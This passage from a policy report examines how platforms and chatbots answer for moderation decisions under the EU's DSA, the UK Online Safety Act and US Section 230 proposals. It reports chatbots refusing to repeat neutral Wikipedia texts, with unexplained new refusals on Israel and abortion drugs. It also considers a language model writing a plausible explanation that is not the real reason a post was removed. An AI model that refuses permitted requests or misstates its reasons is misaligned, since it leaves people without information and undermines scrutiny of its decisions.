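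The system then asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each text. It also submitted the texts to OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks whether content breaks its rules. Because Wikipedia articles have a neutral tone, a model's refusal to repeat one is probably due to the subject rather than to insults or swearing. The system repeated the whole test biweekly, so that a change in the results would point to a change at the company.

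During the summer of 2025, refusal rates across the 3,121 texts ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Unlike OpenAI's models, DeepSeek had high refusal rates on the topics censored in China.

Dai and colleagues also found unannounced changes. In August, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more texts about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends abortion drugs by post. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have been reacting to the bill, but a routine filter update could have had the same effect. Dai and colleagues present these findings as leads for journalists and researchers.

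The test is also limited because few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, and a model that won't repeat an article about abortion drugs might still answer a question about them. The low overall rates also don't show how unevenly refusals are spread across subjects. A 2% refusal rate is a minor nuisance if the refusals are scattered across all subjects, but it is serious if they include nearly everything about one subject.

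When a chatbot refuses to answer a question, it is unclear who could contest the refusal. The DSA gives people reasons and a right to complain when a platform restricts content they have provided, but a person who asks a chatbot a question provides only the question, not the missing answer. The First Amendment doesn't give Americans a right to an answer from a private company either. Users can rephrase the question, try another chatbot or write to the company, which doesn't have to explain the refusal.

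People with a stake in the subject are in an even weaker position. A clinic that prescribes abortion drugs would not find out that a chatbot had stopped discussing them, because only the people who asked would see the refusals. AI Watchman could show the clinic the pattern, but it can't make OpenAI justify the refusals.

If the woman in Case A asked a chatbot to help her describe the arrest, and it declined because the scene was violent, she would have even less information about the decision than she had after the platform removed her video, because the platform had to tell her which rule it had applied.

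## What can people do when a platform removes or hides their posts?

In the EU, the woman in Case A can challenge the removal of her arrest video through the company, an outside body or a court, and she can go to court at any stage. In the adopted text of the DSA from the Council of the EU, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who decides | Time | Cost to her | Does the result bind the platform? |
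|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | the platform | by the time the restriction starts | none | no, it only explains the decision |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | the platform, with qualified staff supervising | no fixed deadline | none | yes, it must reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be wrong |
| Dispute body (Article 21) | a certified outside body that she chooses | 90 days, or up to 180 for very complex cases | none or a nominal fee | no |
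| Court | a judge | often many months | court fees and perhaps a lawyer | yes |

Every service that stores users' content must give reasons for removing or hiding it. Small companies don't have to offer the complaint procedure or deal with dispute bodies, unless they run a very large platform.

### What the platform has to tell her

The statement of reasons must describe the restriction, how long it lasts and the facts behind it. It must also name the rule the post broke, explain how the post broke it, disclose any use of software, and tell the woman how to challenge the decision. If the notice cited only the rule on violent content, she would have to guess what had triggered the classifier. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports that its investigations in 2025 focused on companies that had done a poor job of giving reasons, handling complaints or letting people report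 illegal content.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million statements in the Commission's transparency database with the reports that eight large platforms published about the same six months of 2025. The two often did not match. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, although Meta's own reports described extensive automated moderation. X reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but filed none of them in the database. It recorded nearly all the decisions it did file as made by people on the same day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

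TikTok, by contrast, labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. The database's overall figure of 43% therefore depends heavily on how each company fills in the form. If Meta still files as it did in 2025, the real share is higher. The filings also don't identify the posts, so nobody can use them to check whether a particular removal was right.

### Complaining to the company

The woman has at least six months to complain. People who report a post as illegal can use the same procedure, so the doctor in Case B could complain if the platform decided to leave the accusation up.

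Users challenged 165 million decisions this way in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. That rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to complain when they think they have a good case, and some give up before they find the complaint form.

In April 2024, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta had made it too hard to report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promises to simplify both procedures legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to comply. People will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook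 and Instagram moderation* (2026).

### Asking someone outside the company

By September 2026 there were eleven certified dispute bodies, all free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The platform pays even when it wins the dispute.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. It overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it was able to review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The body judges whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. It can find that a platform misread its rule on violent content, for example, but it can't change the rule.

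The Appeals Centre often can't review the disputed content. In the year to March 2026, it made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of them, the platform had not sent the content, so the user won by default. A default decision doesn't establish that the post was acceptable, and the platform doesn't have to act on it.

The Appeals Centre did see the content in nearly 600 disputes about removed posts, and sided with the user in 52% of them. Only 14 of these disputes concerned the rules on violent and graphic content, which the woman's dispute would also concern, and users won six. Because there were so few cases, her chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds.

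Winning may also take too long to help her. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the photo complied with Meta's rules. Meta did not restore it until March 2026, and news of an arrest would be out of date after a similar delay.

Platforms differ greatly in how often they follow dispute bodies' decisions. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, 90% of TikTok cases ended as it had recommended, but only 13% of Meta cases did. Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, report these figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. People who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69% of the time, compared with less than 7% for Meta.

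User Rights also found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. This figure partly reflects how often platforms failed to cooperate, so it is not an error rate. In disputes where the platform should have supplied a restricted post, User Rights decided 66% without all the information it needed, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fee system rewards dispute bodies for the quantity of their decisions instead of the quality, and they want researchers to study the effects. A body that earns a fee for each case has a reason to attract as many cases as possible. The DSA limits this incentive by capping fees at the body's costs and forbidding it to link its members' pay to who wins, but a body that handles more cases can still employ more people.

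### Proving that a platform hid a post

Many users suspect that a platform has hidden their posts without telling them, which is known as "shadow banning". A platform must tell an author when it downranks a post for breaking a rule, but not when its recommender system ranks the post low because it predicts little interest in it.

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, shared criticism on X of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him that they couldn't find his account. He wrote to X and got an automated reply. He sued, and in January 2024 X's lawyers admitted that the post had broken no rule but had triggered a temporary restriction. X's software for detecting child sexual exploitation had apparently mistaken a post about the subject for an example of it.

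X argued that it had restricted only the account, not a particular post. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this because hiding an account hides every post on it. X also argued that it handles so many posts that having to explain itself to everyone would be disproportionate. The judge noted that the DSA imposes greater duties on large platforms, and ruled that X had broken Article 17 and its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber.

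Mekić represented himself in a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. The case took more than eight months, and he won $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the period of the restriction. In another case, a Belgian court awarded a member of the European Parliament more than €27,000 because Meta had wrongly restricted his visibility without telling him, according to *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024). The court relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

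Anyone could type Mekić's name into X's search box and see that he was missing. Leerssen points out that it is much harder to prove that a platform has pushed a post down in people's feeds. An author could compare the post's audience with that of earlier posts, but audiences vary for many reasons. Without an admission from the platform, the author would probably need its internal records.

The GDPR gives people a way to get some of the records that platforms keep about them. Mekić used his right to see his personal data to request notes from Guano, X's internal moderation system. X sent them with large parts blacked out, saying they contained trade secrets. Judges at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and went through X's objections one by one. In 2026 they ordered X to disclose nearly everything, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold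 only employees' names, which Mekić didn't want, and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reported in April that X faces a fine of €4,000 for each day it doesn't comply.

Mekić had waited two and a half years for these records, and few users would go to such trouble over one post. Users now have easier ways to start, such as the file of labels that X offers to frequent users. Since March 2026 the Appeals Centre has also accepted disputes about downranking.

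### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, an outside reviewer, in 2020 and pays for it through a trust. People anywhere in the world can apply to the Board after Meta has rejected their appeal, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear and prefers those that raise questions important to many users. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and decided just over 50 cases.

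If the Board took the woman's case and ruled for her, Meta would have to restore the video unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and software. Meta doesn't have to accept these, but it responds within 60 days and publishes regular updates on what it has done about them.

The Board has exposed serious problems with automated enforcement. In 2022 it decided a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly put the cartoon in a bank of banned images, and its software removed every copy it found. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. In 2024 the Board examined a case about an AI-generated sexual image of an Indian public figure. A user had reported the image, but nobody at Meta looked at the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it and later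 closed the user's appeal as well.

Meta can be slow to act on recommendations and may adopt only part of them. In a 2021 case about a post on Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the Board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their posts at a government's request. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* describes more detailed notices for posts that a government formally reports as breaking local law. Such a notice wouldn't help someone whose post was removed after an official's informal phone call.

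### If she lived in the United States

No federal law gives American users a general right to an explanation, an appeal or an outside review. Copyright is an exception, because a service that wants protection from copyright claims must usually restore a post if its author objects and the person who complained doesn't sue. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that would require large platforms to explain removals, but the industry has been fighting them in court ever since. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes American regulation as fragmented and largely deferential to companies.

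The woman could use whatever appeal form the platform offers. Because of Section 230 and the First Amendment, a lawsuit would usually have to claim that the platform broke a promise in its own terms, which may contain few promises. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features "at any time and for any reason". The Court of Amsterdam refused to apply that clause because EU consumer law protects people from such one-sided terms. American courts are much more willing to enforce such terms.

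### What moderators and their colleagues want from an appeal

Blackwell has worked on user safety at several technology companies, including Meta and Twitter. In June and July 2022 she held six online workshops with 33 people who worked on or studied content moderation. Some came from companies such as Meta, Google and Discord, and others from universities and non-profit organisations. Nine had been moderators.

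Each group listed what made moderation difficult, then mapped how it worked at the time. The participants redrew their maps to show how moderation would ideally work, and planned how to get closer to that over the next one, five and ten years. Blackwell sorted the transcripts into themes and found broad agreement that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable.

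Participants used "accountable" mainly to mean that users should be able to get mistakes corrected and should have reason to trust the process. They assumed that platforms would make mistakes. One researcher described how TikTok users could press a button to appeal and later learn that a video had broken the rules, without finding out which rule or how. Several others thought people would accept decisions they disliked if they believed the process was fair. One warned that making a detection system more accurate doesn't necessarily make people think its decisions are better.

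This is a useful reminder that platforms need to do more than lower their error rates. But trust can't be the only test, because a company could improve people's opinion of its appeals by writing politer messages. The participants were mostly Western, white and highly educated, and Blackwell recruited many of them through people she knew. None of the sessions included the poorly paid contractors who do most of the reviewing and might have different priorities. The workshops took place before ChatGPT's release and before large cuts to safety teams at Twitter and elsewhere.

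### Does winning an appeal change anything?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued that reviewing posts one at a time is a poor way to hold moderation systems accountable. An appeal can restore the woman's video without changing the classifier, which may remove a similar video the next day. In the billion-upload example, even the higher threshold wrongly removed 499,500 posts. If one author in 20 complained and every complaint succeeded, about 475,000 of those posts would stay down. People with time, confidence and a good command of the language are also more likely to complain, so appeals may do the least for the people most harmed by the errors.

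The Colombian cartoon supports this objection. Hundreds of successful appeals would have made no difference to the next person who posted it, because the mistake was in the bank. But those appeals were also evidence of the mistake. If nearly everyone who appeals the removal of the same image wins, somebody should check why the software keeps removing it.

Dispute bodies can find such patterns across many users. The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 65% of the cases it reviewed about posts removed under rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, and in 70% of those about posts left up after someone reported them as hate speech. Eder and colleagues suggest that companies use such results to clarify their rules, adjust their thresholds and retrain reviewers. Preventing disputes would also save companies the fee they pay for each one.

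That argument is sensible, but it depends on platforms supplying the disputed posts, because a default decision doesn't show why the software made a mistake. Platforms also have to act on what they learn, and a company that restores few of the posts it has lost disputes over seems unlikely to rebuild its classifier because of them. The figures can suggest where to look, but the people who appeal are not a random sample, so a regulator would need to test the system directly to find out how often it makes mistakes.

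### When a language model hears the appeal

Companies are now giving language models work that human reviewers used to do, and some users report that they can appeal only through AI. This could be an improvement for the woman. She can explain in almost any language that the video shows police officers during an arrest, and a language model can read her explanation within seconds. An ordinary classifier would give the video the same score again, and a rushed human reviewer might not read what she wrote.

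A model that reviews appeals against its own removals may repeat its mistakes. Suppose that human reviewers miss 20% of wrongful removals on appeal. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will restore 80% of the posts it wrongly removed. But if the same model reviews the appeals with the same instructions and no new information, it could reject nearly all of them. It might be more accurate than people on average and still perform badly on these posts, because it has already got them wrong. A platform could reduce the problem by using a different model for appeals or by sending a random sample of rejected appeals to human reviewers.

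The DSA bars platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means" and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. It doesn't specify how long a person must spend on a case, or whether anyone has to watch the video. A company might argue that it complies if an employee approves the model's recommendations in batches. The woman would struggle to challenge this because she can't see what the employee did.

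A language model could also easily write the woman a clear, convincing explanation of why her video glorifies violence, even if a separate classifier had removed it for another reason. Article 17 requires the platform to give the facts it actually relied on, so it would need to record them when it made the decision. To check the explanation, a dispute body would need that record and the model's version and instructions, but many platforms currently don't even send these bodies the post.

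## Do risk assessments, audits and data access make platforms answer to the public?

An appeal can restore the woman's arrest video, but it doesn't oblige the platform to find out how many similar videos its classifier removes. The DSA has a second set of duties that cover the whole system, most of which apply only to very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

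### One election rumour and six duties

Suppose that a week before a national election, a user falsely reports that a candidate has withdrawn, and a platform's recommender spreads the post because people are arguing about it. The DSA should deal with the risk of such posts in six stages:

| Duty | What should happen | What the platform decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the main ranking parameters (Article 27) | users learn that the feed favours posts likely to get replies | which parameters to call the most significant |
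| Assess risks every year (Article 34) | the platform estimates how far its ranking spreads election falsehoods | how to define and measure the risk |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35) | it might give replies less weight before an election | which measures to take, and what counts as success |
| Undergo a yearly audit (Article 37) | an outside firm checks the assessment and the measures | which firm to hire |
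| Provide data (Article 40) | regulators and researchers test whether fewer people see the falsehoods | how its research tools work, and whether to contest a request |
| Face enforcement | the Commission can order changes and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover | whether to offer binding promises to avoid a fine |

Article 27 also covers smaller platforms, though not the smallest. A company must explain in its terms why some parameters matter more than others, but it doesn't have to publish their numerical weights. X could probably comply by writing that predicted replies count for more than predicted likes, without revealing that they count ten times as much.

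Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 goes further by requiring services such as Facebook to disclose the central criteria they use to select and order content, and how much weight each has. But Facebook's European company is in Ireland, and the CJEU's ruling on the Czech pornography sites limits what one EU country can demand of services based in another. That gives Meta a strong argument in any German case about its ranking disclosures.

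The yearly cycle is also much slower than the spread of a rumour. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The first audits of the largest platforms covered that month, but the companies published them more than a year later.

### How platforms describe their own risks

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, reviewed seven large services' published reports on elections and public debate. It found little progress between the first reports and the second. The companies mostly blamed bad actors, such as foreign governments and people running fake accounts. They paid much less attention to how their own ranking might spread falsehoods or make public debate worse.

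The companies also listed many measures without showing whether they worked. Liberties and EPD found no figures from before a measure began and no comparisons with what would have happened without it. A platform that changed its ranking for an election campaign could produce both by keeping the old ranking for a random 1% of its users. If those users saw 12 election falsehoods in every 10,000 posts and everyone else saw nine, the new ranking would have cut exposure by a quarter. Platforms routinely run experiments like this to test commercial changes.

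The European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators, and the European Commission jointly published an overview of the first reports. They stated that it was neither guidance nor an evaluation of compliance, so the companies had explained themselves to a body that chose not to judge them at that point.

In *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI* (2021), the legal scholars Yifat Nahmias and Maayan Perel argue that impact assessments work best when people can specify and measure the possible harm in advance. Moderation software keeps changing, and people disagree about what it should achieve, so an assessment may leave out the most important questions about speech. Their argument is persuasive for a risk as vague as harm to "civic discourse", but weaker for a false report that a candidate has withdrawn, because a platform can count how many people saw it.

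### Auditors who check the paperwork

Each company pays for its own audit. The auditor grades the company's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

A single negative grade is enough to make an audit's overall opinion negative. In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 of the 23 audited services received a negative opinion overall. Yet KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, reports that 79% of the grades were positive and only 6% were negative. A reader who sees only the overall opinion therefore can't tell a company with one minor failing from a company with many serious ones.

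A positive grade may not mean much either, because a company could earn one by carefully following a bad plan. John Albert of the University of Amsterdam read all 19 reports from the first round for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) and found that when auditors assessed the duties to identify and reduce risks, they mostly checked procedure. They asked whether the company had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure.

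Auditors have also avoided the most disputed questions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised its members that they should often give no opinion on a duty the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. In the first round, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no opinion on some duties concerning risk.

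X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored this advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation and advertising affected risks. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy keeps borderline posts online but limits how many people see them. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without asking whether it also created any. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating.

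Companies are allowed to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it. But Albert reasonably asks what an audit is worth if a company can reject the findings and then replace the auditor.

The audits' tests were often shallow. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the public versions of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors accepted the age users had typed in. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the company tells minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures. TikTok's auditors admitted they couldn't confirm whether users' choices had changed the recommendations throughout the year.

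TikTok got a worse grade where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive grades. This may give auditors who want to keep a client a reason to test less and disclose fewer limits.

Solarova and colleagues would add tests with simulated users. An earlier study of this kind used TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it recommended to them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations without running such a test would have believed this false one.

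### What researchers can retrieve

Under Article 40, researchers have been able to request publicly available data since 2023. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to apply for internal data, such as records of how a recommender behaved. *Puppets or partners* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data, and warns that researchers may have to say precisely which internal data they need before they know what exists.

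Lack of funding makes it harder for researchers to get platform data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which researchers need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long process of applying for data.

Bekavac and Mayer, who also audited X's code, measured what data researchers get once a platform grants them access. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), they ran a TikTok account before the 2025 German election and an Instagram account before the 2024 American election. They used software to record every post the two accounts were shown, more than 4,000 in total, and then looked for those posts in the companies' official research tools.

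Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For these, TikTok's tool supplied 17% of the accompanying data that a user's browser receives, and Meta's supplied 42%. The missing data seemed to include labels for fact-checks and downranking, so a researcher could find the rumour about the candidate without learning whether the platform had tried to limit its spread.

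Political posts also disappeared faster. At the last check, 54% of the political posts from TikTok were still online, compared with 79% of the others. These figures come from one account on each platform, so they might differ for other users. Both companies require every researcher to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. If the platform removed the rumour after a million people had seen it, researchers using the official tool might have nothing left to study.

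Courts can help outside groups get data from platforms, but rarely in time. In February 2025, less than three weeks before the German election, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access to public data about the election. X challenged the order.

### The first fines

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three grounds. X sold its blue checkmark to anyone without verifying who they were, which misled other users. Its database of advertisements was hard to use and contained errors. X had also put obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data.

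Two larger fines followed:

| Company | Date | Fine | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | misleading checkmarks, a poor advertising database, obstacles for researchers |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | a risk assessment based on general facts about online shopping |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | failure to assess and reduce the risks of illegal products |

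The Temu decision is important because the Commission judged the substance of a risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods and had not properly examined whether its recommender made the problem worse. Many of the chargers and baby toys that mystery shoppers bought on Temu failed safety tests. The Commission would find it harder to prove that a company had underestimated harm to public debate, because that harm can't be tested in a laboratory.

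AliExpress's fine was the largest under the DSA at the time (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The Commission found that the company's checks on products were easy to get around because sellers could list an item in the wrong category (quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal (Mishcon de Reya, *The Digital Services Act*).

X, its owner Elon Musk and its parent company each brought a case in the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X also had to propose changes. It promised researchers free access to public data, faster decisions on their applications, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to collect public data with their own software. The Board considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X meant to audit the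 changes. The European Commission still accepted it in July after clarifying several points, according to its *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make the changes. It must then carry out every recommendation the auditor makes, which it doesn't have to do after its yearly audit.

None of these fines was for how a social network ranks posts. The closest cases have only reached preliminary findings, which the companies can still contest. In February 2026 the Commission criticised TikTok's endless scrolling, and TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission objected that the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends (European Commission, *Commission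 preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission's investigation of X's recommender, which now covers ranking with Grok, is still open.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk in its first four yearly assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged. If the Commission is right, Meta told its regulator about the problem four times without solving it, which is good evidence that requiring platforms to write risk assessments achieves little by itself.

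Campaigners are more hopeful. Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that X sued, argues in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that companies can no longer rely on their own private judgements. She points to another preliminary finding, in which the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". The Commission now seems willing to reject a weak assessment, but it took about three years to get this far, and the EU's courts have yet to review most of its reasoning.

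### Britain's named managers

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 also makes companies assess and reduce risks, but it covers less speech. It deals mainly with illegal content and content harmful to children. Parliament dropped a plan to regulate content that is legal but harmful to adults, so platforms have no general duty to deal with the rumour about the candidate unless spreading it is a crime. It may be a crime if a foreign government is behind the rumour.

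The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's requests for information. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to make the company comply. Ofcom's codes separately advise companies to put a named person in charge of safety.

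This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because the company can't later claim that nobody in particular was supposed to reply. But the threat of prosecution is mostly for withholding information or disobeying certain child safety orders. A manager who chose a harmful ranking weight and told Ofcom about it truthfully would not be committing a crime.

Ofcom's early fines went to much smaller companies than Meta or X. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, including one for its risk assessment. In December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. Before its fine, 4chan, which is American, had sued Ofcom in the United States, arguing that British regulators have no power over it. Fines are hard to enforce against a company that has no staff or money in the regulator's country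 and refuses to pay.

The Act has nevertheless changed what large platforms do. When its rules on protecting children took effect in July 2025, companies such as Reddit and X introduced age checks in Britain. Platforms also restricted lawful speech. BBC Verify reported within days that X and Reddit were hiding some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who hadn't proved their age. The woman's video of a violent arrest could easily be hidden in the same way.

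### Where a duty made a difference

The clearest example in the EU is TikTok Lite. In April 2024, TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The DSA requires a very large platform to assess risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and the Commission said TikTok had not done so. On 22 April, the Commission threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August made a binding promise to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

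Here a specific duty, a missed deadline and a credible threat led TikTok to give up a new experiment within days, but it kept the feed that earns most of its money.

Meta's research tool once gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later, shortly after the Commission had preliminarily found that it was not giving researchers adequate access to data. Bekavac and Mayer found that 51% of the Instagram posts they studied met the first limit, 89% the second and 98% the third. The changes gave researchers access to posts from smaller accounts, where rumours often start. The timing suggests that the Commission's pressure led to the second reduction, though Meta might have made it anyway.

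In both cases the platform answered to the Commission, which could ask questions, reject the reply and impose a penalty. That meets Bovens's definition of accountability. The public can read the published reports but can't demand better ones. As Peers notes, the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaking the DSA. The woman could not make the platform reveal how often its classifier mistakes news for violence, and the doctor could not make it test whether its ranking spreads false accusations. They would have to persuade a regulator or a researcher to look into it.

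### Can a regulator influence speech that it can't ban?

Critics of the DSA fear instead that platforms will answer to the Commission too readily. The risks covered by Article 34 include negative effects on civic discourse, which lawful posts can cause. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce these risks, and the Commission decides whether they have done enough. A company may hide lawful posts that officials dislike rather than risk a fine of 6% of its turnover. Officials would not have to ask for any particular post to be removed, so there would be no request to challenge in court.

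These critics' best example is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, published in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. In it, Breton reminded Musk of his duty to limit the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or the other commissioners. But he oversaw enforcement, and he had linked a possible penalty to an interview with a presidential candidate.

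The fine against X risked rekindling tensions with Washington over free speech, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). In Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026), a critic named Portaru argues that the case will affect how the whole DSA is enforced, and that due process and fundamental rights are at stake.

The Commission replies that the DSA doesn't specify which lawful posts platforms should remove. It points out that companies must also assess risks to freedom of expression, and that nearly all moderation decisions enforce the platforms' own terms. It is right that the fine against X concerned checkmarks, advertisements and data, not opinions. The point about platforms' own terms is less convincing, because a company under pressure can rewrite its terms, and its later decisions would then count as voluntary.

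Much depends on which measures the Commission accepts. If a platform hides "divisive" posts, someone has to decide which opinions are harmful. Giving replies less weight before an election avoids that decision, because the change applies to every party's posts. But even this neutral change would affect lawful speech. The woman's video would attract many replies arguing about the police, so it would probably reach fewer people, and the platform would not have to tell her because she had broken no rule.

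## Should the law widen liability for recommended content, and what would that do to lawful speech?

When a regulator fines a platform, the doctor in Case B gets nothing. Several bills in the United States would instead let people sue over more of what platforms recommend, to make companies pay for harm they can now ignore. But companies might protect themselves by hiding lawful posts, such as the woman's arrest video in Case A.

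Much depends on what a claimant has to prove. Lawmakers can choose among three main standards:

| Standard | When the company pays | What the doctor could recover | The company's easiest protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | whenever an unlawful post does harm | the whole loss | hide anything doubtful |
| Knowledge-based liability | when it knew about the post and left it up | the loss from views after it knew | remove whatever people complain about |
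| Negligence | when it failed to take reasonable precautions | the loss those precautions would have prevented | take the precautions and keep records |

### What the proposals would change

The simplest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which ten senators from both parties support. It would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Its sponsors want people harmed online to be able to sue companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*. But the bill creates no new right to sue and no standard of fault, so judges would have to apply existing law. When they did that before 1996, some services that moderated content were legally worse off than services that didn't. Experts therefore warn that platforms might censor too much or stop moderating, The Washington Times (2026)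 reported.

A House bill from Harriet Hageman would end Section 230 even sooner, at the end of December 2026, according to The Epoch Times' *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier*. Hageman also objects to the law's protection for removing "otherwise objectionable" posts, and would protect platforms only when they remove unlawful ones. That might appeal to the woman in Case A. But in *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge considers the idea untenable because *Moody* treats moderation as the platform's own protected expression.

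The U.S. Senate's *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025) would keep Section 230 and add a duty to it. Social media companies would have to "exercise reasonable care in the design, training, testing, deployment, operation, and maintenance" of software that uses personal data to recommend posts. The duty covers only bodily injury or death that was "reasonably foreseeable by the provider" and "attributable, in whole or in part" to the software. The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly compares the duty to a manufacturer's responsibility for a design that foreseeably hurts people. Claimants could seek punitive damages, and companies couldn't force them into private arbitration.

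The doctor couldn't sue under this bill for a damaged reputation, because that isn't a bodily injury. If a user who believed the accusation attacked the doctor, the doctor could sue, since the bill also covers injuries that users inflict on others. But the doctor would have to prove that the attack was foreseeable, and the Buffalo families lost on that point in New York's highest court.

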